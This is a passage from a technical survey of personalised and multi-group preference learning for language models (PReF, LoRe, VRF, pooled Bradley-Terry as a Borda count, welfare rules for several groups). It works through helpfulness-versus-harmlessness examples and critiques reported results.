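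This is encouraging, because the volunteers were real and didn't know that the two halves had different purposes. But some of the gain may have come from changes that nearly everyone liked. A better test of individual weights would compare the response personalised for each volunteer with one personalised for somebody else.

LoRe's results are harder to assess because a later test contradicts some of them. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) reran LoRe on the same three datasets. The table shows how often LoRe correctly predicted the choices of users who were not in the training data, compared with a single Bradley-Terry reward model for everyone.

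| Dataset | LoRe, original test | One reward model, original test | LoRe, later test | One reward model, later test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most diverse users | 93.3% | 86.4% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| Reddit summaries, 100 choices per training user | 66.2% | 60.0% | 61.0% | 59.0% |
| PRISM | 71.0% | 61.0% | 59.7% | 60.2% |

The PersonalLLM users are simulated, while the other datasets contain real people's choices. On PRISM, Bose and colleagues had fewer than four choices per new user on average. They still reported a ten-point advantage over the single reward model, but the advantage disappeared in the later test.

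The results may differ because the tests used different underlying models. Bose and colleagues learned only a linear layer on top of a frozen pretrained reward model, which leaves less room to overfit, while Lee, Kweon and colleagues fine-tuned all of a 0.6-billion-parameter model. Whatever the reason, the gain from personal weights seems to depend heavily on the setup. The Reddit dataset is better evidence for personal weights than PRISM because LoRe was ahead there in both tests, although Bose and colleagues had only 20 new users in that dataset.

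### Choosing informative questions

A system that can choose which pairs to show needs fewer answers. PReF looks for the pair whose difference in reward is most uncertain for this user. It measures the information collected so far with the matrix

$$H = \sum_s p_s (1-p_s)\, d_s d_s^\top + \lambda I,$$

where $d_s$ is the difference in question $s$, $p_s$ is the predicted chance of choosing the first response, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty on long weight vectors. The uncertainty about a new pair with difference $d$ is proportional to $\sqrt{d^\top H^{-1} d}$.

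Suppose a user has answered 10 questions with differences of (1, 1), each with a predicted probability of 90%, and $\lambda = 0.1$. The uncertainty is then about 4.4 times as large for a (1, −1) question as for another (1, 1) question. The rule therefore selects a question about the trade-off, which the existing data can't determine. PReF finds the most uncertain direction and uses the base reward functions to generate two responses that differ in that direction, so it doesn't have to search a fixed list for a suitable pair.

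In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones. They conclude that 10 to 20 answers are enough to determine a user's weights. That seems optimistic if it means precise weights, given how uncertain two weights were after 20 choices in the worked example. But better responses may not require precise weights. In the running example without a KL penalty, a rough idea of the balance was enough to pick an answer.

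More base functions can describe users in more detail, but they also require estimating more weights. With 40 answers per user, PReF gained little from using more than six base functions.

### Uncertainty about a user's weights

PReF and LoRe return a single weight vector for each user, however many choices the user has made. Variational reward factorisation (VRF), by Lee, Kweon and colleagues, replaces this vector with a probability distribution. A network turns each of the user's choices into a Gaussian, which is a best guess about the user's preferences with a margin of error. VRF multiplies these Gaussians, so more precise guesses count for more, and the combined estimate's margin of error shrinks as choices accumulate.

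Each base reward function also has a Gaussian in the same space. A function gets more weight the closer its Gaussian is to the user's in centre and width. Computing a new user's weights this way takes 0.6 milliseconds, compared with 83 to 114 milliseconds for methods that run an optimisation for each user, not counting the time the language model needs to read the choices.

VRF was the most accurate method on all three datasets, but its lead was small on choices made by real people. It predicted 62% to 63% of those choices correctly, compared with 60% to 62% for LoRe. The gain in calibration was larger in some cases. On PRISM, the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies was 8.4 percentage points with a single reward model and 2.7 with VRF. On the Reddit data, VRF reduced the gap from 13.5 to 7.6 points with 100 choices per training user, but increased it slightly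 with 150, from 11.6 to 12.2.

It is less clear that these gains come from representing uncertainty about users. To avoid overconfident predictions, VRF divides the predicted difference in reward by $\sqrt{1 + \pi s^2/8}$, where $s^2$ is the variance of the base functions' differences under the user's weights. In the running example, a user with weights of (0.69, 0.31) who compares A with C has differences of 1 and −1, so $s^2$ is about 0.85. The division lowers the predicted chance of choosing A from 59.5% to 58.3%. It would do so even if thousands of choices had already established the weights, because $s^2$ measures how much the base functions differ on a pair rather than how uncertain the user's weights are.

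### Learning from one user to the next

The methods above learn shared reward functions from a large dataset before a new user arrives. Puech and colleagues study a service that starts with no data. Users arrive one at a time, and each asks 24 questions. For each question, the service picks two of six teaching styles, such as a rigorous prover or a Socratic guide, and the user chooses between the resulting answers. Both answers count towards the service's score, so an informative comparison lowers the score if one of the answers is bad.

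The CODuel method fits a distribution over weight vectors to the users who have finished. It uses this distribution as its initial guess about the next user and updates that guess after every choice. If past users fall into a few types, a couple of choices may be enough to recognise a new user's type. Starting from this distribution could make the estimate worse if a new user is unlike the earlier ones, so CODuel uses it only while doing so predicts finished users' choices better than learning about each user from scratch.

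Puech and colleagues tested CODuel on students simulated by a language model. They measured how much worse the displayed answers were than the best available pair, and what share of this loss each method removed compared with showing random pairs. Across three sets of new students, CODuel removed 44% to 48% of this loss, and a version that did not learn from earlier students removed 27% to 30%. An oracle given the best weights for every student removed 81% to 85%.

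The form of the initial guess mattered. Two existing methods learned only the average of earlier students' weights and used a fixed spread around it. They removed 23% on one set of students, less than learning about each student from scratch did. In development tests, a single Gaussian did as well as CODuel's mixture of several Gaussians, as long as it also learned how students' weights varied around the average.

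In this setting, planning ahead to ask informative questions reduced the loss by only 0.5% compared with always showing the two answers that looked best, and the difference was not statistically significant. PReF gained much more from choosing its questions, perhaps because it could generate any pair of responses and was not penalized for showing poor ones.

### Weights that depend on the prompt

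All these methods use the same weight vector for all of a user's prompts, but Shapira and colleagues point out that people's preferences also vary across contexts. A user might pick the full answer over the refusal 95% of the time for ordinary questions and 45% of the time for medical ones. With equal numbers of each, the overall figure is 70%, as in the worked example, and the fitted weights would be wrong for both kinds of question.

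Puech and colleagues reply that the scores can depend on the prompt even if the weights don't. A student may want a proof when asking about a definition and numbered steps when asking about a computation. If one of the scores measures how well a style suits the question, a fixed weight on that score can favour different styles for different questions. Their tests partly support this. The oracle with fixed weights removed 81% to 85% of the loss, while showing each student their best fixed pair of styles removed 66% to 76%. Some of the loss that remained under the oracle came from inconsistencies in the simulated students' judgements, so not all of it is evidence against fixed weights.

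Bose and colleagues make a related point about a version of PAL in which the user's ideal response depends on the prompt. Its reward has the form

$$r_u(x,y) = w_u^\top G(x)^\top f(y),$$

where $f(y)$ describes the response and $G(x)$ is a matrix that depends on the prompt. The weights on the features of the response are $G(x)\,w_u$, so they change from prompt to prompt. But one can also treat $G(x)^\top f(y)$ as a list of base reward functions with fixed weights $w_u$, which makes this a special case of LoRe. Whether the weights or the scores depend on the prompt is then partly a matter of notation.

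Everyone shares the same $G$, so this reply works only if people adjust to prompts in similar ways. Suppose one user wants caution only on medical questions and another only on legal ones. The model then needs separate base functions for medical and legal caution, each with its own weight. Two objectives in ten contexts could require 20 weights per user, too many to estimate well from 15 answers. Lee, Kweon and colleagues leave personalisation that adapts to the query for future work.

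The reply is also weaker when a developer has chosen the reward functions in advance. If a harmlessness model gives the same scores to medical and ordinary refusals, no fixed weight can make harmlessness count for more in medicine. The developer can check for this by fitting the weights separately to each kind of prompt. In the example of the user who is more cautious about medicine, the log-odds of choosing the full answer are 2.94 for ordinary questions and −0.20 for medical ones. With 100 choices of each kind, the gap is more than six standard errors, so the developer is very unlikely to miss it. With 10 of each, the gap is about two standard errors, and the developer could easily miss a smaller but still important difference.

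## Groups as objectives, or groups as weightings of shared objectives

Once a system has fitted weights for many users, a developer with a single model has to decide how to use them. The options depend partly on how the developer defines a group. Some papers give each group its own reward function, and others give all groups the same reward functions with different weights.

### Two definitions of a group

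Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, study what they call parties. A party is a lasting source of preferences, either one person or a stakeholder group that several annotators represent. Each of the $N$ parties has its own reward function $R_g(x,y)$, and the developer looks for the one policy that maximises

$$F\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[R_1], \dots, \mathbb{E}_\pi[R_N]\big).$$

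Here $F$ is a welfare function, such as the average or the minimum, that combines the groups' average rewards into one number. The problem has the same form as a multi-objective one, with groups in place of objectives, so Xiong and Singh treat it as a special case of multi-objective RLHF. They do the same with a similar proposal by Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*.

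Xiong and Singh's own definition keeps the objectives' reward functions $r_1, \dots, r_m$ the same for everyone. Group $g$ has a weight vector $w^{(g)}$ and an exponent $p_g \le 1$, and its reward is

$$R_g(x,y) = \left(\sum_{i=1}^m w_i^{(g)}\, r_i(x,y)^{\,p_g}\right)^{1/p_g}.$$

This is the weighted p-norm again. The exponent can differ between groups, so two groups can agree on the weights and still disagree about whether a high score on one objective makes up for a low score on another.

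In practice the two definitions are closer than they look. Zhong and colleagues assume that each party's reward has the form

$$R_g(x,y) = a_g \cdot U^\top \phi(x,y) + C_0,$$

where $\phi$ is a long list of features from a pretrained model, $U^\top$ condenses it to a short list, $a_g$ contains the party's weights on the short list, and $C_0$ is a constant. Park and colleagues use the same structure without the constant, and allow a neural network to do the condensing. So their groups also weigh shared scores differently, much like the users in PReF and LoRe. But nobody has named these scores. They are whatever best explains the groups' overall choices, whereas Xiong and Singh's objectives are criteria such as harmlessness, each with its own comparisons.

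The table sorts methods by whether the weights are known in advance and how many weightings there are.

| | One group | Several groups |
|---|---|---|
| Known weights | MODPO, rewarded soups, MOD | MOPO with a target set for each group |
| Learned weights | Williams's weighted sum, fitted to a dataset of human choices | PReF, LoRe, and the version of MOPO that learns weights from the objectives people name |

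The methods of Zhong and Park belong in the same category as PReF and LoRe if we count unnamed features as objectives. Otherwise, the groups in Zhong's and Park's methods have no weights on objectives.

### How several groups collapse into one

Suppose all groups share the same reward functions and use weighted sums. The developer maximises an average of the groups' rewards, in which group $g$ has a share $\zeta_g$ and the shares sum to one. Then

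$$\sum_g \zeta_g\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[w^{(g)} \cdot r\big] = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\Big(\sum_g \zeta_g w^{(g)}\Big) \cdot r\Big] = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\bar w \cdot r].$$

The averaged weights $\bar w$ are non-negative and sum to one, because each group's weights do. The KL penalty is the same for every group, so subtracting it from both sides changes nothing. The best policy for all the groups is therefore the best policy for one user with weights $\bar w$.

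This also works in reverse. Training for one user with weights of (0.7, 0.3) is the same problem as training for a population in which 70% of people care only about helpfulness and 30% only about harmlessness.

(If the groups send different prompts, the calculation holds for each prompt separately, with each group's share among the people who send that prompt. A question that only one group asks gets that group's weights.)

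For example, two groups of equal size might have weights of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), which average to (0.5, 0.5). The table shows what each group gets from the full answer A, the hedged answer B and the refusal C, without a KL penalty.

| Policy | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A for everyone | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| B for everyone | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C for everyone | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
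| Coin flip between A and C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A for group 1, C for group 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

No single policy can average more than 0.5, because no response's two scores add up to more than 1. Separate policies give each group 0.9. With a KL penalty at $\beta = 0.1$, the best penalised values are 0.48 for a single policy and 0.79 for separate ones.

It is tempting to conclude that multi-group RLHF is just multi-objective RLHF with averaged weights. That conclusion needs four premises:

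1. Every group scores responses with the same reward functions.
2. Each group's overall reward is a weighted sum of these scores.
3. The developer wants the highest average reward across groups, and the groups' rewards are on a common scale.
4. Everyone gets the same policy.

Even then, the result only identifies the best policy for given weights. It doesn't show how to learn the weights.

The weighted-sum premise fails if, for example, group 2 judges a policy by the lower of its two average scores. If group 1 keeps its weights of (0.9, 0.1), the coin flip between A and C has the highest average across the two groups. That policy is also optimal for linear weights of (0.5, 0.5). But averaging the two groups' weights gives (0.5, 0.5) only if we assign group 2 weights of (0.1, 0.9), as if it cared mostly about harmlessness.

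Whether everyone must get the same policy depends on the product. A public notice has to be the same for all its readers, but a chatbot can answer different users differently. Zhong and colleagues consider only a single policy. Park and colleagues also consider training a policy for each person or for each cluster of people, assigning each person to the cluster whose reward model best predicts their choices. Using more clusters fits people more closely but leaves less data for each reward model. In the example, two clusters are enough to give everyone 0.9.

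Training separate policies also takes less compute when groups share objectives. With two objectives and a thousand groups, a developer can train one policy per objective and combine the two for each group with MOD. If every group had its own unrelated reward function, the developer would have to train a thousand policies.

### What data the developer needs

Even if only the averaged weights matter, a developer can't safely ignore groups and fit one set of weights to everyone's choices. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) takes the average of users' utilities as the target for training. With linear utilities, only the direction of the average weight vector affects the range of policies that different penalty strengths can produce, but fitting to pooled choices can get even that direction wrong.

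Suppose 30% of people prefer A to C with a reward gap of 4, and the other 70% prefer C to A with a gap of 1. The average gap is 0.5 in favour of A. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first group chooses A 98% of the time and the second chooses it 27% of the time, so A gets only 48% of all choices. A reward model fitted to the pooled choices would therefore rank C above A. A strong preference can't raise someone's chance of choosing A above 100%, so it counts for less in the pooled choices than in the average gap.

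Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, prove that pooled training ranks responses by their Borda scores in the ideal case of unlimited comparisons and a separate reward for each response. A response's Borda score is the chance that a random person prefers it to a random alternative. A developer who pools the data has therefore chosen a voting rule, probably without realising it.

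Pooling can also hide compromises. Zhong and colleagues give an example with three alternatives, here called X, Y and Z. Half the population gives them rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other half gives them 0, 0.5 and 1. Every pair then splits the pooled votes evenly, so a single reward model can't pick out Y as the compromise. With separate reward functions, a rule such as maximising the minimum selects Y. (Zhong and colleagues consider only deterministic policies here. A coin flip between X and Z would also give each half an average of 0.5.)

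Shapira and colleagues propose learning a distribution over reward functions without knowing who made each choice. The share of reward functions that score one response above another has to match the share of people who prefer it. This preserves disagreement on each pair, but it can't always show which preferences on different pairs are held by the same people. Suppose half the people rank the alternatives X, Z, Y and the other half rank them Y, Z, X. Each pair again splits evenly, but the compromise is now Z. Distinguishing this case from the previous one requires a record of which choices came from the same person or group.

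If the groups share their objectives, a developer can save a lot of labelling. Anyone can provide the comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and each group has to provide only enough choices to estimate its weights. If each group has its own reward function, every group has to provide enough comparisons to learn that function.

### How many numbers describe a group

Park and colleagues calculate how much sharing features reduces the number of parameters. With $d$ pretrained features, separate linear reward functions for $N$ people require $Nd$ parameters. Condensing the features to a shared list of $k$ scores requires $dk$ parameters for the condensing step and $k$ more for each person, or $dk + Nk$ in total. With 1,000 people, 4,096 features and eight shared scores, that is about 41,000 parameters instead of 4.1 million. If someone has already supplied reward functions for two objectives,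 only two weights per person are needed.

Zhong and colleagues prove a corresponding bound on the error in each party's estimated reward. With $n$ comparisons per party, the error is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(k^2 + \frac{d k^2 \log d}{N} + \log\frac{N}{\delta}\right)}.$$

The middle term comes from learning the shared scores, and it shrinks as the number of parties grows. The $k^2$ term comes from each party's own weights, so adding parties doesn't reduce it. The proof requires the parties' weights to vary in every direction of the shared scores. If all parties had the same weights, their choices would reveal only one combination of the scores, however many parties there were.

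Zhong and colleagues ran a simulation with 24 parties, 24 features and three scores shared by all the parties, as their joint estimation method assumes. At every sample size they report, estimating all the parties' rewards jointly led to better policies than estimating each party's reward separately. Joint estimation also did better than pooling everyone into one reward model, and the gap remained large even with more data.

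Small groups have the most to gain from sharing information across groups. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) point out that a method with a separate reward model for each group performs poorly when the worst-off group is a minority. They instead learn traits that the groups' annotations have in common.

### Trade-offs within a person and between people

Someone who weights helpfulness and harmlessness equally is no better or worse off with A than with C, because the gain in helpfulness offsets the loss in harmlessness. When the developer in the two-group example replaces C with A for everyone, group 1 gains 0.8 and group 2 loses 0.8. The average doesn't change, but nobody in group 2 gets anything in return for the loss. Calling the change neutral assumes that 0.8 means as much to one group as to the other.

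People's choices can't establish how strongly each group cares, because fitted weights mix strength of preference with consistency. Suppose group 1 chooses more consistently, so its fitted weights are (2.7, 0.3), while group 2's are (0.1, 0.9). The average is (1.4, 0.6), or (0.7, 0.3) after normalising, and the best policy without a KL penalty always writes A. If the developer normalises each group's weights first, the average is (0.5, 0.5). Without that step, more careful readers would have more influence.

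Annotators' consistency may also correlate with their views. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) analyses PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, and finds that the most consistent annotators rated harm more strictly than the least consistent ones. If the same is true of comparisons, adding up raw rewards would favour stricter views about harm without anyone having decided that it should.

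Asking for ratings on a fixed scale doesn't solve the problem. *PEBS* (2026) notes that some annotators compress a 0–100 scale, some stretch it, and some start from a different baseline. In *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) use a result from utility theory to show that averaging ratings is legitimate if everyone agrees on the best and worst outcomes and gives them the same top and bottom scores. Reference translations might make this possible in machine translation, but open-ended writing has no single best response. The condition also fails in the two-group example, because group 1's favourite response is A and group 2's is C.

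A developer can still choose a common scale, but different reasonable choices can lead to different policies. Suppose group 1 makes up 55% of users and has weights of (0.6, 0.4), while group 2 has weights of (0.1, 0.9). The average, weighted by group size, is about (0.38, 0.62), which favours C. The developer could instead rescale each group's rewards so that its worst response scores 0 and its best scores 1. Group 1 then scores A at 1 and C at 0, group 2 does the reverse, and A wins by 0.55 to 0.45. Group 1 has less influence when the weights sum to one because its scores for A and C then differ by only 0.2.

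Zhong and colleagues warn that the constant $C_0$ in their reward functions, which sets the zero point, may change the best policy even though it doesn't affect anyone's choices. Suppose one group cares only about helpfulness and another only about harmlessness, and the developer picks the response with the highest product of the two groups' rewards. If $C_0 = 0.1$, the developer picks B, which gets $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, against $1.1 \times 0.1 = 0.11$ for A or C. If $C_0 = 1$, A and C tie for highest at $2 \times 1 = 2$, against $1.4 \times 1.4 = 1.96$ for B.

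With the welfare functions of Zhong and colleagues, multiplying everyone's rewards by the same positive number never changes the choice, but adding the same amount to everyone's rewards can change it. Park and colleagues use a family for which adding never changes the choice but multiplying can. Neither affects the choice under a simple average. Like most rules in both families, however, a simple average gives a group more influence if only that group's rewards are scaled up.

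Trade-offs between people also give them a reason to exaggerate their preferences. Suppose two equal groups have true weights of (0.7, 0.3) and (0.1, 0.9). The average is (0.4, 0.6), so everyone gets C. If group 1 instead says it cares only about helpfulness, the average becomes (0.55, 0.45) and everyone gets A, which raises group 1's true reward from 0.3 to 0.7. A user who exaggerated to a personal model would only make it suit them less well.

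Park and colleagues propose charging people for the effect of their reports on others, as in some auctions, and prove that honest reporting is then the best strategy in their model. They suggest that a government could impose such charges, or that a company could adjust what it pays its annotators. They consider this realistic, though ordinary feedback collection includes no such charges or adjustments.

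### Two groups and a joke

The remaining premise is that every group scores responses with the same reward functions. Suppose someone asks for a wedding toast, and the choice is between one with a risky joke and a plain one. Both groups weight helpfulness and harmlessness equally. They agree that the joke toast scores 1 on helpfulness and the plain toast 0.6, and that the plain toast is harmless. But group 1 thinks the joke is harmless too, while group 2 finds it offensive and scores its harmlessness at 0.

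| | Joke toast | Plain toast |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1's reward | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Group 2's reward | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Now suppose the developer uses one harmlessness model for everyone, and it scores the joke 0.5. If the weights must sum to one, the developer can reproduce the groups' preferences only by assigning weights of about (0.78, 0.22) to group 1 and (0.22, 0.78) to group 2. The developer would then wrongly conclude that group 1 cares little about harm.

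The fitted weights would also affect answers to other prompts. By their true weights, both groups are indifferent between the full answer A and the refusal C. But with the fitted weights, $\beta = 0.1$, and a reference model that writes A and C equally often, group 1's policy would write A about 260 times as often as C. Group 1 would get detailed answers to dangerous questions because it tolerated a joke. A developer who also had choices between A and C could notice the problem, because no single weighting would fit both kinds of pair.

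Adding an objective fixes the model. The harmlessness score now covers only harms that both groups recognise, so both toasts get 1. A third reward function gives −1 to offensive jokes and 0 to everything else. Weights of (0.5, 0.5, 0) for group 1 and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) for group 2 reproduce all four numbers in the table, and both groups are again indifferent between A and C. The groups now share all their reward functions and differ only in how much they care about offensive jokes.

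With enough objectives, we can represent any set of groups as weightings of shared objectives. In the extreme case, each group's reward function becomes an objective, and each group puts a weight of 1 on its own objective and 0 on the others. We are then back to treating groups as objectives. The assumption of shared reward functions therefore rules nothing out unless we limit the number of objectives. We would learn something about what people disagree on if three objectives explained a thousand groups, but not if we needed a separate objective for each group.

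### How many objectives people need

The number of objectives also depends on whether weights can be negative. If some people like long answers and others dislike them, one length score is enough when weights can be negative, but otherwise the model needs separate scores for length and brevity. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) tested this on simulated users with conflicting tastes, comparing LoRe, which doesn't allow negative weights, with a method that does. With one shared reward function, LoRe predicted 51% of new choices correctly and the other method predicted 89%. With two, LoRe also reached 89%.

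Learned objectives are also hard to interpret because different lists of objectives can fit the same choices, as with PReF's base functions. For example, weights of 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.1 on harmlessness give the same rewards as weights of 0.5 on their sum and 0.4 on helpfulness minus harmlessness. With objectives learned from overall choices, we can therefore compare two groups' total rewards for a response, but not how much each group cares about harmlessness. We can learn that from separate harmlessness comparisons, which is a practical advantage of Xiong and Singh's definition.

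Individual weights may not improve predictions of users' choices. Eldagla and colleagues split each user's weights into a part that everyone shares and a personal deviation. Setting the deviations to zero makes the method treat all users as one group. On 200 users of Community Alignment, a dataset of real people's choices with a median of 225 pairs per user, this changed accuracy on new choices by less than 0.1 percentage points. For users who were not in the training data, fitting personal deviations never beat using the shared weights, and with five choices per user it lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points. On PRISM, a user's own fitted reward predicted their choices no better than another user's did.

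They also found a bug in LoRe's published code that formatted chosen and rejected responses differently, so a model could tell them apart without learning anything about people's preferences. Fixing it reduced LoRe's accuracy on new choices from about 98% to about 59%, roughly the same as the pretrained reward model it started from. Bose and colleagues indicated in private correspondence that the bug had affected their published figures. It probably explains much of why a later test failed to reproduce LoRe's advantage on PRISM.

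These results don't show that people share the same weights. When Eldagla and colleagues planted two groups with opposite tastes in the PRISM data, their method's accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, so the method would probably have found an equally strong split among the real users. It could have missed a weaker one. It could also have missed disagreements that its features don't capture, because all the features came from one frozen reward model. If that model represents a risky joke and a harmless one the same way, no choice of weights can separate people who disagree about the risky one.

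## Training one model for several groups

When everyone gets the same model, someone has to decide how much each group's preferences count. The simplest approach is to pool everyone's comparisons and fit a single reward model to them.

### What a reward model learns from pooled choices

Suppose two groups of equal size have weights of (2, 0) and (0, 2), so the first cares only about helpfulness and the second only about harmlessness. The table shows how often people pick the first of two responses, depending on how much better it is on each objective.

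| Difference (helpfulness, harmlessness) | Group 1 | Group 2 | Pooled | Pooled log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 88% | 50% | 69% | 0.80 |
| (0, 1) | 50% | 88% | 69% | 0.80 |
| (1, 1) | 88% | 88% | 88% | 2.00 |

No single weight vector fits all three rows. The first two rows require weights of (0.80, 0.80), but these give log-odds of 1.60 in the third, or 83% instead of 88%. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that a single Bradley-Terry model can't in general represent a mixture of several.

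The error is small here, and the balance between the objectives is right because the groups are the same size. If group 1 makes up 80% of people, the average weights are (1.6, 0.4), a ratio of 4 to 1, but the pooled log-odds for the first two rows are 1.42 and 0.31, a ratio of 4.6 to 1. Pooling then gives the minority's concern less weight than its share of the population.

### A lower bound on the mismatch

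Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove that one reward model must differ from a group's own by at least a certain amount. They describe each reward function by a list of parameters, $\phi_u$ for group $u$ and $\phi^*$ for the pooled choices, and show that

$$\|\phi^* - \phi_u\| \;\ge\; \frac{\varepsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{4D}.$$

Here $\eta_u$ is the group's share of the population, $D$ is an upper limit on the length of the feature vectors, and $\varepsilon$ measures how distinctive the group's choices are. With two groups, $\varepsilon$ is the distance between their choice probabilities, so it is 0.76 if one group picks a response 88% of the time and the other 12%. The bound is four times as high for a group with a 20% share as for one with 80%.

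A second theorem uses this mismatch to bound how much reward is lost compared with a policy trained for that group alone. The term $\varepsilon(1-\eta_u)$ is not squared in the printed bound, although the proof sketch squares the mismatch, which suggests it should be.

The argument assumes that rewards are linear in a fixed set of features and that one reward function reproduces the pooled choices exactly. The second assumption can fail, as the table above shows. With more than two groups, the bound covers only a group whose choices are the furthest from some reference group's, so a group with middling preferences may get no bound.

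Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result for training with a single reward. But any single policy, including the one their method produces, has the same problem if the groups want different things. In the two-group example from the previous section, each group could get 0.9 from its own policy, but no single policy can give both groups more than 0.5. The theorem therefore supports training separate policies at least as much as it supports training one policy differently.

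### Pooled training as a Borda count

Pooled training ranks responses by their Borda scores, where a response's score is the chance that a random person prefers it to a random alternative. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove this for any "hidden context", meaning anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity or the instructions the annotator received.

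The theorem holds because, when a Bradley-Terry model fits the data as well as it can, the number of wins it predicts for each response equals the number the response actually got. A response's predicted wins rise with its score, so ranking responses by score is the same as ranking them by wins. The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can give each response any score.

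Siththaranjan and colleagues show that this ranking matches the average utility across people if individual deviations from the average are independent between responses and follow the same well-behaved distribution for each. That condition fails when one response is divisive and another isn't.

Their example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Suppose information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, has a utility of 10 for the 20% of students with low incomes and −1 for the rest, who find it a slight nuisance. The average utility is 1.2, so the chatbot should include the information if the aim is to maximise that average. But 80% of students prefer answers without it, so the reward model learns to score those answers higher.

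*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that the Borda count can also rank a response below another even when it beats every other response head to head. Suppose 60% of people rank three responses X, Y, Z and 40% rank them Y, Z, X. X wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others. Y wins 40% against X and 100% against Z, an average of 70%, so the Borda count ranks Y first. Whether that is a mistake is debatable, since 40% of people rank X last and nobody ranks Y last.

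More worryingly, the response that pooled training ranks first can depend on how often the developer samples each response for comparison. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of people. One type gives three responses rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the other gives them 3, 9 and 4, so the second response has the highest average reward. If the third response makes up 2% of the samples and the other two are equally common, pooled training ranks the second response first. At 4%, it ranks the first response first, although nobody's preferences have changed. The example already assumes unlimited data, so collecting more would not help.

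The study found a similar effect with groups of real people. It used a Pew survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider buying an electric car, and estimated rewards for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. "Not too likely" ranked first by Borda count, while "not at all likely" ranked first by average reward. Changing the mix of alternatives changed the Borda winner. The study treats survey answers as if they were responses people had chosen between, so it gives little evidence of how often this happens with chatbots.

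The Borda count has the advantage of limiting the influence of people with extreme preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to such people could be dangerous. But a developer who wants this protection should choose the rule deliberately, knowing that annotators can gain from misreporting their preferences under it.

### Four rules for choosing one policy

If a developer has a reward function for each group, two common ways to combine them are to maximise the average reward, weighted by group size, or to maximise the reward of the worst-off group. Xiong and Singh propose two more, based on the target sets they use in MOPO. Each group's target set contains the reward vectors that the group considers good enough.

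| Rule | Goal | What the developer needs besides comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | Highest average group reward | A share for each group, and a common scale |
| Worst-off group | Highest reward for the group with the lowest | A common scale and a common zero point |
| Consensus | Smallest distance to the vectors that satisfy every group | A satisfactory level for each group |
| Malfare | Smallest combined distance to the groups' target sets | A level and a share for each group, and an exponent |

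The next table applies the first two rules to the full answer A, the hedged answer B and the refusal C. Group 1 has weights (0.9, 0.1) and group 2 has weights (0.1, 0.9). There is no KL penalty.

| Policy | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average, equal groups | Average, 80% in group 1 | Worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.1 |
| Always B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
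| Always C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.1 |
| Coin flip between A and C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When the groups are the same size, A, C and the coin flip tie on the average, while the worst-off rule selects the coin flip. If the policy must always write the same response, the worst-off rule selects B. With 80% of people in group 1, A has the highest average, but the worst-off rule still selects the coin flip because that rule ignores group sizes.

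Consensus selects the policy whose average reward vector is closest to the intersection of all the target sets. Suppose each of two groups wants a reward of at least 0.6. No policy achieves (0.6, 0.6), the lowest reward vector that satisfies both, and the closest policy is again the coin flip. If each group wanted only 0.1, every policy in the table would satisfy both groups, so the rule would rank the policies equally.

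Malfare combines the groups' separate distances from their target sets. If group $n$ has share $\zeta_n$ and distance $d_n$, the developer minimises

$$\Big(\sum_n \zeta_n\, d_n^{\,2q}\Big)^{1/q}, \qquad q \ge 1.$$

At $q = 1$ this is the average squared distance, and as $q$ grows it depends more on the group furthest from being satisfied. In the example with 80% of people in group 1 and a level of 0.6, the best policy at $q = 1$ writes A 57.5% of the time and C otherwise. Group 1 gets 0.56 and group 2 gets 0.44, which is a compromise between the results of the other rules.

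The distances are between reward vectors, so they don't directly measure how much reward a group lacks. A shortfall of 0.1 in a group's weighted reward is a distance of 0.11 if the group has linear weights of (0.9, 0.1), but 0.14 if its weights are (0.5, 0.5). A group with balanced priorities therefore gets somewhat more influence, with no obvious justification.

MOPO handles both consensus and malfare by changing how it picks the linear weights for the next round. For consensus, it moves towards the nearest point in the intersection of the groups' target sets. For malfare, it adds up the directions to the separate target sets, weighting each group in proportion to $\zeta_n d_n^{2q-1}$. A group twice as far from its target set as another group of the same size gets twice the weight at $q = 1$ and eight times the weight at $q = 2$. The convergence guarantee is weaker for larger $q$. Halving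 the part of the error bound that comes from running a limited number of rounds takes four times as many rounds at $q = 1$ and 16 times as many at $q = 2$.

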